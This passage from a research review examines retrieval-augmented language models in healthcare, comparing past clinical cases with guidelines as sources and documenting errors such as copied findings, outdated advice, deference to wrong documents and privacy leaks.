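A similar problem arises when the drafting model and the judge have the same gaps in their knowledge. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that agreement between the two may then reflect shared ignorance, and they recommend choosing a judge from a different model family. This could reduce the models' shared errors, but it would not remove errors from the past replies.

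### Tests on real errors and in working clinics

No prospective test of a checker that uses past cases seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, only one of 49 studies of LLM judges in health care involved a judge that had reached routine use. None tested whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time, which matters for a checker whose archive keeps growing.

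*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find real errors in reports, but it retrieved three similar examples only to help the models classify errors by type. The researchers collected 1,551 errors that radiologists had made in their daily work. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 89% of the errors in the main test set. In a smaller set, it wrongly flagged 3% of correct reports. The researchers excluded errors that required another look at the scan, so the results cover only mistakes that a reader could detect from the text.

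*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics, where some clinicians used a checker called AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. The report does not describe the tool as using past cases, so it shows that a checker can help in practice but not that similar cases would improve one.

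*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found a less favourable balance in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from visits where clinicians had used a language model for advice. This model, too, does not appear to have drawn on past cases. In 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that was no longer in the final notes. In 115 visits, the model gave actively harmful advice, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. Clinicians made no changes to their notes in 62% of visits, so even a correct warning may have no effect.

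## Past cases compared with guidelines and literature

A checker that relies on past replies can only compare a draft with what clinicians usually write. Guidelines, textbooks and research papers offer a different standard, because they state general rules and often the evidence for them.

### Does this cat scratch need a rabies vaccine?

In the wound-care data, three doctors gave different advice about a cat scratch that had left a "blood mark". One advised against a rabies vaccine, while the other two said it depended on the cat or the area.

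If a system retrieves only the "no" for a similar patient, the model gets the answer without the assumptions behind it, which may have been a healthy pet and a country with little rabies. A guideline states such conditions. CDC's *Rabies PEP Algorithm* (2026) is a decision chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for post-exposure prophylaxis (PEP), the treatment that prevents rabies after a possible exposure. It classes owned cats as low risk, and the decision then depends on whether the animal is healthy and available for ten days of observation. If the cat is still healthy after that, the patient does not need PEP. But the chart classes cats as high risk if the scratch happened in a country with an elevated risk of rabies.

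The doctors worked in the United States, where fewer than 10 people a year get rabies, according to CDC's *Clinical Screening for Rabies PEP*, but the question came from a Chinese forum. China CDC's *What to do if bitten by a cat or dog* calls for immediate vaccination after a scratch from an animal whose rabies status nobody can determine. WHO (2018) recommends PEP without delay even for minor scratches that do not bleed, and puts scratches that go through the skin in its most serious category. *Rabies post exposure prophylaxis delivery* uses bleeding as the practical test for that category, so the blood mark may place this scratch there. A model that copied the plain "no" could give dangerous advice to the next patient.

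A complete answer needs support from several sources:

| Part of the answer | What can support it |
|---|---|
| When a scratch calls for a vaccine | a guideline that applies where the patient lives |
| Whether the skin bled | the patient's message and photograph |
| Whether the cat is healthy and someone can watch it | the patient or the cat's owner |
| How to word a short reply, and what else to mention | past replies |

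Someone still has to apply the guideline, even when it is the right one. In *Assessing clinicians' Post-Exposure Prophylaxis recommendations for rabies virus exposures in Hunan Province* (Li, Rainey and colleagues, 2021), observers classified the wounds of 196 patients at Chinese rabies clinics. They agreed with the clinic staff on the WHO category in only about half of the cases.

### Which models benefit from documents

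In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) report the clearest success. They tested Llama 3.2-11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, on 100 invented consultations about the iodine-based dyes used in CT scans. A radiologist found hallucinations in 8 of the answers without retrieval and in none with it. In one case, the model without retrieval gave a total dose of 5–10 mL for a three-year-old weighing 15 kg. With retrieval, it calculated 22.5–30 mL from the child's weight.

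Finding no hallucinations in 100 answers doesn't show that retrieval eliminates them, because a true hallucination rate of 3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The three commercial models in the study also had no hallucinations, even without retrieval, so the documents corrected a weakness in Llama that those models did not show on these questions. The radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval.

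Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, which tested 14 models on 449 exam questions using a collection of 123 guideline and textbook documents. Every model scored higher with retrieval, nine of them significantly. Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 25% to 57.5%, while the best model, DeepSeek R1, rose only from 86.9% to 88.1%. Some of Llama's gain may have little to do with cardiology, because it favoured answer "A" without retrieval and, for unclear reasons, stopped doing so with retrieval.

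Retrieval did not reliably help models answer questions about antibiotics given before dental work to protect some patients from endocarditis, a heart infection. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, asked language models 28 true-or-false questions, five times each, and retrieved passages from the 2021 American Heart Association guideline. With retrieval, accuracy fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and stayed at 78.6% for GPT-4o. When the prompt began by describing the model as an experienced dentist, only Claude did worse with retrieval.

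These results are weak evidence that retrieval does harm, because none of the changes was statistically significant and the scores without retrieval came from the team's earlier study. Mourão and Juliasse (2026) add in a letter, *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, that such scores depend on the whole set-up, including the prompt and the retrieval settings. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest that large models had already learned this guideline, and that its key rules are in tables, which are hard to retrieve.

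The scoring may also have penalized caution, because Rewthamrongsris and colleagues counted expressions of uncertainty as wrong. With retrieval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing, yet its responses to 27 of the 28 questions were consistent across all five runs. The model may often have declined to answer because the retrieved passages did not settle the question, and in a clinic that could be better than guessing.

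### Wrong passages, ignored passages and overstated claims

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage of the process, because final scores cannot show why retrieval helps or fails. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style questions, with and without 16 passages from sources such as PubMed, guidelines and textbooks. The experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages, the citations and the 800 answers.

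With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0% (12 fewer answers out of 200). Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The experts agreed only moderately about factual errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the results show no sign of the improvement that developers expect.

Much of the trouble came from the search. Only 22% of the passages supported any of the facts a correct answer had to contain, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. This definition of relevance is strict, since an "irrelevant" passage could still support some other true statement, which may be why 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements that cited such passages were correct. Irrelevant passages misled Llama more often. Its statements were correct 85.5% of the time when they cited an irrelevant passage and 93.8% of the time when they cited a relevant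 one.

GPT-4o also cited only about half of the relevant passages, and Llama about a quarter. The next table gives the percentage of essential facts that the answers contained, without and then with retrieval.

| Passage supporting the fact | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 68.2 → 71.7 | 50.5 → 56.9 |
| Found but not cited | 65.3 → 60.6 | 57.2 → 56.0 |
| Not found | 64.2 → 62.1 | 51.3 → 44.8 |

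Retrieval helped only when the model cited the right passage. The comparison makes retrieval look somewhat better than it is, because an answer that includes a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it. Even so, the bottom row shows that when the search missed a fact, Llama was less likely to mention it than if it had received no passages.

Finally, a claim can go further than the passage it cites. A model might read that a patient does not need PEP if an owned cat stays healthy for ten days, and write that cat scratches do not need a vaccine. The citation would be real and relevant, but the answer would leave out the conditions. Even when Llama cited a relevant passage, 6.2% of its statements were false. Llama also supplied references of its own, which made up 37.8% of the total, and Kim and colleagues could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of these.

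They then tried two remedies on multiple-choice exams. A filter, trained on the experts' relevance labels, removed unhelpful passages. Query rewriting used the model's first answer as a new search query. These are Llama's scores with 16 passages, in percent:

| Exam | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Filter | Rewriting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
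| MMLU | 73.8 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

Using both was better than standard retrieval on every exam, but not always better than using only one. With GPT-4o, the combination raised scores by up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two harder exams, but not on the three where the model already did well. A filter like this might also remove poorly matched past cases.

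### Checking claims against cardiology guidelines

Documents can also serve to check an answer after the model has written it. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested this with 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. Their system works in five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory.
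2. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into single claims.
3. A search finds five guideline passages for each claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the passages support the claim, refute it or leave it open.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the system checks the new answer, up to three times.

The team ran four versions of the search three times each, which produced 1,920 final answers. They then audited all 606 claims that the checker had refuted on its first pass. A physician confirmed only 284 as hallucinations, so the checker's count was about twice the confirmed number. Of the rest, 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline.

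Most of the real errors were nearly correct statements, such as one with a shifted threshold or one with "is recommended" in place of "should be considered". Citing a guideline for something it does not contain was among the rarest types of error, at 10.2%.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 final answers (1.7%) still had a genuine error, and describe this as a roughly tenfold reduction in hallucinated content. However, that compares 284 claims with 32 answers. The number of hallucinated claims fell from 284 to 49, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of those 49. These counts exclude false claims that the checker accepted.

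To estimate how many false claims the checker missed, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing its verdicts. The estimated error rate was 3.2%, or about 452 false claims among the 14,274 that the checker accepted, so it may have missed more false claims than it caught. The estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 95 to 963 false claims), but at that rate there would be about one undetected error for every four answers, far more than one would expect from the 1.7% figure.

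The search worked best when it was limited to the relevant section of the relevant guideline. It caught 47 of the 59 distinct hallucinations over three runs, compared with 42 for an unrestricted search. But the researchers knew which section each question came from, and a patient would not. They also didn't test retrieving passages before answering, so the study can't show whether guidelines are more useful at that stage or for checking answers afterward.

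### What the reviews found

Basu and Huynh reviewed 44 studies up to April 2025, 18 of which examined RAG, and report that RAG reduced hallucinations by 30–50%. This is a range of published results, not a pooled estimate, because the studies measured different things. They rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality.

Few studies measure whether a system is safe. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care:

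| What the study did | Studies (of 157) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated safety formally | 45 | 28.7% |
| Evaluated the search separately | 47 | 29.9% |
| Checked whether sources supported the answers | 41 | 26.1% |
| Tested the system in or near real clinical work | 17 | 10.8% |

About 70% of the studies would therefore not show whether the search was bad or the model ignored good results. Human evaluation was more common, used in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed.

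### Currency, traceability, style and format

Documents are easier to keep current than past replies. In Rewthamrongsris and colleagues' earlier study, GPT-4o without retrieval cited heart-infection guidance from 2007. With the 2021 guideline available, all ten models identified it as the current one. A past reply has a date but rarely includes the edition of the guideline it was based on. For example, WHO replaced its 2010 rabies recommendations in 2018, but an older reply in an archive would not show this. A document collection also goes out of date if nobody removes the old editions, but its owner can replace one guideline more easily than find every reply that relied on it.

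Documents are also easier to trace than past cases. Masimov and colleagues recorded the source of each of their 627 guideline records, so a reader can check a claim against the original table or paragraph. A past reply can be traced to a clinician's decision, but often not to the reasons for it, and a hospital could not normally show one patient's messages to another. Still, a citation is useful only if the passage supports the claim. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

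Past cases are better than guidelines and literature for showing style and format. CDC's chart doesn't show how to explain the risk to a worried patient in two sentences, or which value to enter for wound type. In the CT study, giving Llama documents raised its average clinical accuracy score from three LLM judges from 14.2 to 21.5 out of 25, but its structure score rose only from 7.8 to 8.3 out of 10. Its answers were already well organized, which left less room for improvement. In the medical-image tests, by contrast, exemplars improved one model's format but not its accuracy.

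Local practice is harder to assign to one source. A hospital's written protocol can be retrieved like any guideline, and Wada and colleagues found improvements mainly in questions that needed such protocols or recent guidelines. Practices that aren't in a protocol, such as which nurse arranges rabies vaccinations, may appear only in past replies.

### Combining cases with other sources

Guidelines and past cases could complement each other, since an answer could take the rule from guidelines and the wording from past replies. *MED-COPILOT*, for instance, pairs its search for similar patients with clinical guidelines. A developer could measure what each source adds by running the same questions with neither source, with cases alone, with guidelines alone and with both. Clinicians would need to score factual errors separately from style.

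Some systems retrieve past conversations as if they were documents. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* reports that retrieving real doctor-patient dialogues made answers more readable, accurate and factually grounded than answering directly. An answer grounded in other patients' dialogues may still be wrong for the new patient. Because the comparison was with no retrieval, it does not show whether retrieving guidelines would have worked better.

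In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a design that separates the effects of two methods, although the second was not a guideline. Seven open models had to work out from a description of a seizure which of seven brain regions it started in. The researchers gave the models three retrieved cases, shuffled the order of the regions, or did both. The baseline used neither method but combined five answers, as the versions with shuffling did. Six of the seven models scored higher with both methods than with the baseline, but the gain in accuracy was significant in a paired test for only one model.

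The researchers also tested simply copying the label of the most similar case, which gave an F1 score of 55.7. But some descriptions appeared in the data more than once. When the researchers kept identical descriptions on the same side of the split between stored and test cases, the score fell to 50.4. When they did the same for cases from the same publication, it fell to 49.0.

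## Errors that retrieved cases bring in

Copying the label of the most similar case, as in the seizure study, works when both patients have the same problem. When they don't, the retrieved case can add a false statement to an answer that would have been right without it.

### Another patient's findings

The clearest evidence comes from chest X-rays, where a radiologist's report shows which findings the patient had. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images, write three reports on each of 100 X-rays: one from the X-ray alone, one with the reports on the three most similar X-rays in a store of 400, and one with three deliberately mismatched reports. A program labelled all the reports for 14 conditions. The last column of the table counts X-rays for which the model reported a finding that was in the retrieved reports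 but not in the radiologist's.

| Reports in the prompt | F1 for findings | X-rays with a finding from the wrong patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0 of 100 |
| Three similar | 0.402 | 76 of 100 |
| Three mismatched | 0.043 | 98 of 100 |

Retrieving similar reports doubled the F1 score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have called retrieval a success. Some of the 76 errors could be coincidence, since a model might wrongly report fluid around the lungs and a retrieved report might happen to mention it too. To check this, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports written from the X-ray alone with the retrieved reports that the model had not seen. For 18 X-rays, a wrong finding in the model's report also appeared in a retrieved report.

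The model also copied whole phrases. With similar reports in the prompt, 95% of its reports contained at least eight consecutive words from a retrieved report that were not in the radiologist's. One copied phrase gave the position of a "right sided PICC line", a tube that runs from the arm to a vein near the heart. A clinician who trusted that report might look for a tube that the patient never had. Another copied phrase said that the patient's right breast was absent.

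Patients with normal X-rays were especially at risk, because the search retrieved at least one abnormal report for 24 of the 28 normal X-rays. Idoko and colleagues blame the encoder, which seems to match anatomy and camera position more than disease. But the mix of cases in the store probably matters as much. If 72% of the stored X-rays were abnormal, as in the test set, three reports drawn at random would include an abnormal one 98% of the time (1 − 0.28³). The search did slightly better, at 86%. Adding more normal cases to the store might help, though nobody has tested this here.

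The rates would probably be lower with a better model. LLaVA-1.5 has no special training in radiology and missed most of the radiologists' findings with or without retrieval, so it had little information of its own to check the retrieved text against. The 100 X-rays also came from only 27 patients.

One remedy is to retrieve less text. *AR-RRG* (2026) notes that a whole report covers several regions of the chest, and only some may be relevant to the new image. It describes an earlier system, RA-RRG, which retrieves key phrases instead and reduces invented objects and false comparisons without fine-tuning. However, loose phrases probably don't show the model what a complete report looks like. Software could also flag any long run of words that a draft shares with a retrieved case. This check would need few resources, but it would miss paraphrases and wrongly flag stock phrases such as "keep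 the wound clean and dry".

### Earlier scans that never took place

The model also copied the phrase "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT". Invented references to earlier scans are an old problem in this field, because radiologists routinely compare a new image with the last one. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched the reports in MIMIC-CXR, the public X-ray collection that Idoko and colleagues also used, and found that 76.3% contained at least one of 18 words such as "unchanged", "prior" or "stable". Not every use is a comparison, since "bony changes" describes a single image. A system that reuses sentences comparing images may describe the heart as "unchanged" in a patient's first X-ray.

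Ramesh and colleagues worked on a system that builds each report from stored reports or sentences, so anything in the store can end up in the output. They therefore cleaned the store. They estimated that rewriting every report with GPT-3 would cost $92,000, or $16,560 if a smaller model first picked out the sentences that needed it. They instead trained a small model to delete comparisons with earlier scans, which was cheaper and worked better. The best BERTScore rose only from 0.229 to 0.235. (The paper reports this as an absolute improvement of 2.57%, but it is a relative one.) However, if a report says only that "heart size is stable", deleting the comparison leaves no information about whether the heart is enlarged.

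Later work changed the model instead. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used pairs of reports, one that mentioned earlier scans and one that GPT-4 had edited to remove them. For each pair, training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ( β [ log(P(g) / P₀(g)) − log(P(b) / P₀(b)) ] )

where g is the edited report, b is the original, P is the probability that the model now gives a report and P₀ is the probability it gave before this training. σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the edited report becomes more likely relative to the original. Since most lines are the same in both reports, Banerjee and colleagues also tried giving those lines half weight or none.

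| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 1.34 | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| Pairs, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 64% |
| Pairs, shared lines at half weight | 0.28 | 85% |
| Pairs, shared lines ignored | 0.39 | 70% |

The first column of numbers is a keyword count over 1,383 test cases, and the second comes from experts who read 33 of them. The version with the fewest false references had major errors in 28 of the 33 reports, compared with 21 before the training. This difference may be chance because the sample is so small, but the equally weighted version looks like the safer choice. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports hardly helped, perhaps because GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references. Partly cleaning a case store could also do little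 for the same reason.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, gave the model real earlier scans during training, where they existed, so that it could learn to make comparisons only when it had an earlier scan. In tests without earlier scans, this reduced the share of reports with comparison words from 43.8% to 25.8% for the summary section and from 22.9% to 10.7% for the detailed findings. Some of the remaining cases may be harmless, because the word list included "developing" and "persistent", which can describe a single image. This remedy requires further training, in their case on hundreds of thousands of reports, so a hospital that uses a commercial model can usually only clean its store of past cases.

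### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

A retrieved case can also make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would have answered correctly by itself. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this with 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses. They asked each question once without a document and once with a document, sometimes changing the answer in it. When a model had been right without the document and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

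Plausible errors were more dangerous than absurd ones. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for psychosis, when used for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. With the correct document, it answered 30 mg, but it also accepted a document that gave 45 mg. It rejected documents that gave 3, 12 or 300 mg and answered 20 mg again. A model is likely to pass on a slightly wrong dose from a past reply, or a dose that was right for a heavier patient.

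Newer medical tests show the same weakness. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) paired each yes-or-no question about treatments with one correct and one incorrect web document. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models tested.

| Model | No document | Correct one | Incorrect one | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
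| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

These figures need to be read with caution. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a model that always answered "no" would score nearly as well as GPT-4o did without documents. The models were also instructed to answer from the document, so some of their wrong answers came from following that instruction. Presenting past cases only as examples might do less harm.

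The order of the documents also mattered. GPT-4o scored 13 points higher when the correct document came first. But the models in Rabow and colleagues' image tests tended to favour the last exemplar, so developers can't assume that one order suits every model.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether models would reject implausible treatments described in a prompt. They replaced the treatment in summaries of real clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, a household object or a poison. The nine models, which included GPT-5-mini, mostly accepted the results. One response suggested that a SIM card in a trial report might be a flat, absorbable material. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a similar problem in diagnosis, using a test that added misleading evidence for a wrong diagnosis to patients' cases. Accuracy was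 up to 26.7 percentage points lower when this evidence was strong than when it was weak. The misleading evidence caused errors even when the model already had enough information to reach the right diagnosis.

Wu and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model answers with and without the document, and the software keeps the answer with the higher confidence score, based on token probabilities. These scores are higher when the model has a document, so the better version ranks each score against others produced the same way, with or without a document. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. It cut errors from following a wrong document by about two-thirds but quadrupled errors from ignoring a correct one. The method requires two answers per question and a model that provides token probabilities.

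Adding four more documents to the prompt also helped GPT-4o resist a false one. It gave up 38% of its correct answers instead of 58%, while its accuracy with a correct document fell only from 94.1% to 92.2%. Claude Opus benefited less, and its accuracy with a correct document fell further, from 93.9% to 84.3%. Adding past cases may offer less protection, since a clinic's replies can all contain the same mistake.

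### Retrieved patterns and a correct classifier

In the diagnosis system of Feto and colleagues, a classifier predicts the disease before the language model writes its answer. The classifier, a neural network trained on simulated blood-test results, was right in 88 of the 96 cases with readable output. The prompt contained its top three predictions and three descriptions of typical blood-test patterns. The finished answers mentioned the correct diagnosis in only 69 cases, so in at least 19 cases the language model left out a correct diagnosis that was in its prompt.

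Feto and colleagues attribute this to the retrieved patterns, and give an example in which the patterns led the model away from a correct diagnosis of polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease. Their explanation is plausible because the store held only 19 patterns for 103 diseases and the search always returned three, so many patients must have received only patterns for diseases they did not have.

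The patterns came from medical guidance, not past patients, but a small case store would have the same gap. Feto and colleagues did not run the model without the patterns, so the study doesn't prove that retrieval caused the errors. The simulated results also did not always move in the direction a real disease would cause. The classifier had learned these inconsistencies, while the language model was comparing the results with descriptions of real patients.

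A simple safeguard would be to show the classifier's diagnosis separately and alert a clinician whenever the language model disagrees. In this study, the two disagreed on the leading diagnosis in 24 of 96 cases. The classifier was wrong eight times overall, so it was right in at least 16 of those 24. The alert would have been useful, but would have sent a quarter of all cases to a clinician.

### Old advice and local habits

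A similarity search ignores the date of a clinician's reply. Suppose a clinic changed its advice on a certain dressing last year, and the store has eight replies from before the change and two from after. If all ten are about equally similar to the new question, a search for two cases has a 62% chance of returning only old replies. The *ClashEval* results suggest that the model will often follow them even if it would have given the newer advice without them.

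Local peculiarities in the retrieved cases spread to answers in the same way. Karim and Uzuner acknowledge that their system's answers can reproduce the gaps and biases of the training cases. The biases can be in the mix of patients as well as in the advice. For example, their data include few infected wounds.

There is little direct evidence on how often old cases cause errors. The closest discussion, by Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, is about searches of a patient's own record. They argue that clinicians are less likely to notice missing or outdated information than an invented fact. All eight clinicians in their ongoing interviews raised hallucination as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

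The usual remedy for unsupported claims is a link to the source, and a link to a dated reply would at least show how old it is. But Roberts and colleagues note that few users check such links. A link also can't show a newer reply that the search missed. An expiry date on each case, or a rule that removes the affected cases whenever a guideline changes, would be more reliable. Both require someone to maintain the store, and both shrink it, which is a serious drawback for a collection as small as the 279 wound cases.

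### When no stored case fits

Most of the systems that retrieve past cases return a fixed number of them, even when none is a close match. If the store has no cases about burns, a question from a patient with a burn might retrieve two cases about grazes, along with advice meant for grazes. Karim and Uzuner, for example, retrieve two cases and describe no minimum similarity for them.

The obvious remedy is a similarity threshold. The system keeps a stored case xᵢ only if

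s(x, xᵢ) ≥ τ

where s is the similarity to the new case x and τ is a cut-off that the developer chooses. If no case passes, the system can answer without retrieved cases, perhaps using fixed exemplars to preserve the format. Or it can abstain, which means giving no answer and passing the question to a clinician.

A similarity threshold works only if low similarity predicts errors, and in Idoko and colleagues' X-ray study it did not. They divided the X-rays into four groups by the similarity of the best match. The share with a finding from the wrong patient was 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%, from the least similar group to the most. The encoder rated nearly everything as similar, with best-match scores between 0.86 and 0.98. An encoder with a wider range of scores might do better, but a developer would need to check this on cases with known answers before relying on a threshold.

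Idoko and colleagues then asked what would happen if the system kept only reports whose findings overlapped with the patient's. They measured overlap as the number of shared findings divided by the total number of distinct findings across the two reports. If the new X-ray shows fluid and an enlarged heart, and a stored report lists fluid and pneumonia, the overlap is 1/3. The table gives averages per X-ray.

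| Reports kept | Number kept | Findings in them that the patient lacked | Share of the patient's findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% |
| Most similar only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% |
| Overlap of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% |
| Overlap of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% |
| Only those with no extra findings | 1.28 | 0 | 27% |

The 0.2 rule removed 61% of the false findings and none of the useful coverage. It also kept abnormal reports out of the evidence for all 28 patients with normal X-rays. But the rule used the radiologist's findings for the new X-ray, which a working system would not have. When Idoko and colleagues replaced them with the model's own reading of the image, coverage fell to 16%. They suggest using a dedicated X-ray classifier, which would add its own errors. They did not generate new reports from the filtered evidence, so the effect on the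 final text is unknown.

Relying on the model to abstain is unlikely to be enough. Mo and colleagues allowed their models to answer "uncertain", and the models sometimes did so when given only the question, but rarely when the prompt included trial reports. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the real treatment with something absurd or toxic raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. It seems safer for software to reject poor matches before they reach the model. This would mostly disadvantage patients with rare conditions, who would more often get an answer without similar cases or have to wait for a clinician.

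### Patients' privacy

If the model repeats part of another patient's case, private details can reach someone who has no right to see them. The copied phrases in the X-ray study, which described devices, illnesses and past operations, show that this can happen unintentionally. The risk is greater when the answer goes straight to a patient than when a clinician at the same hospital reads it first.

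The first safeguard is de-identification, which removes names, record numbers and other identifying details. It makes a leak less harmful but doesn't stop the model from copying, even from a dataset like MIMIC-CXR that was already de-identified. A rare disease or an unusual injury may still identify a person, especially in a small town, and photographs of wounds can show a face or a tattoo. Removing more detail lowers the risk but makes the case less useful as an exemplar.

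Access limits are the second safeguard. A hospital can keep the store and the model on its own computers, let each department search only its own cases, and record who runs each search. Researchers need approval and a signed agreement to use MIMIC-CXR. Idoko and colleagues also treat the model's reports as restricted data and will not publish them. Such limits make results harder for outsiders to check, and dividing a store by department leaves each search with fewer cases.

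Privacy can also conflict with keeping advice current. De-identification often removes or shifts dates, and a system can't filter out old replies if the records no longer show when clinicians wrote them. Keeping only the year, or the edition of the guideline in force at the time, would preserve most of the information the filter uses.
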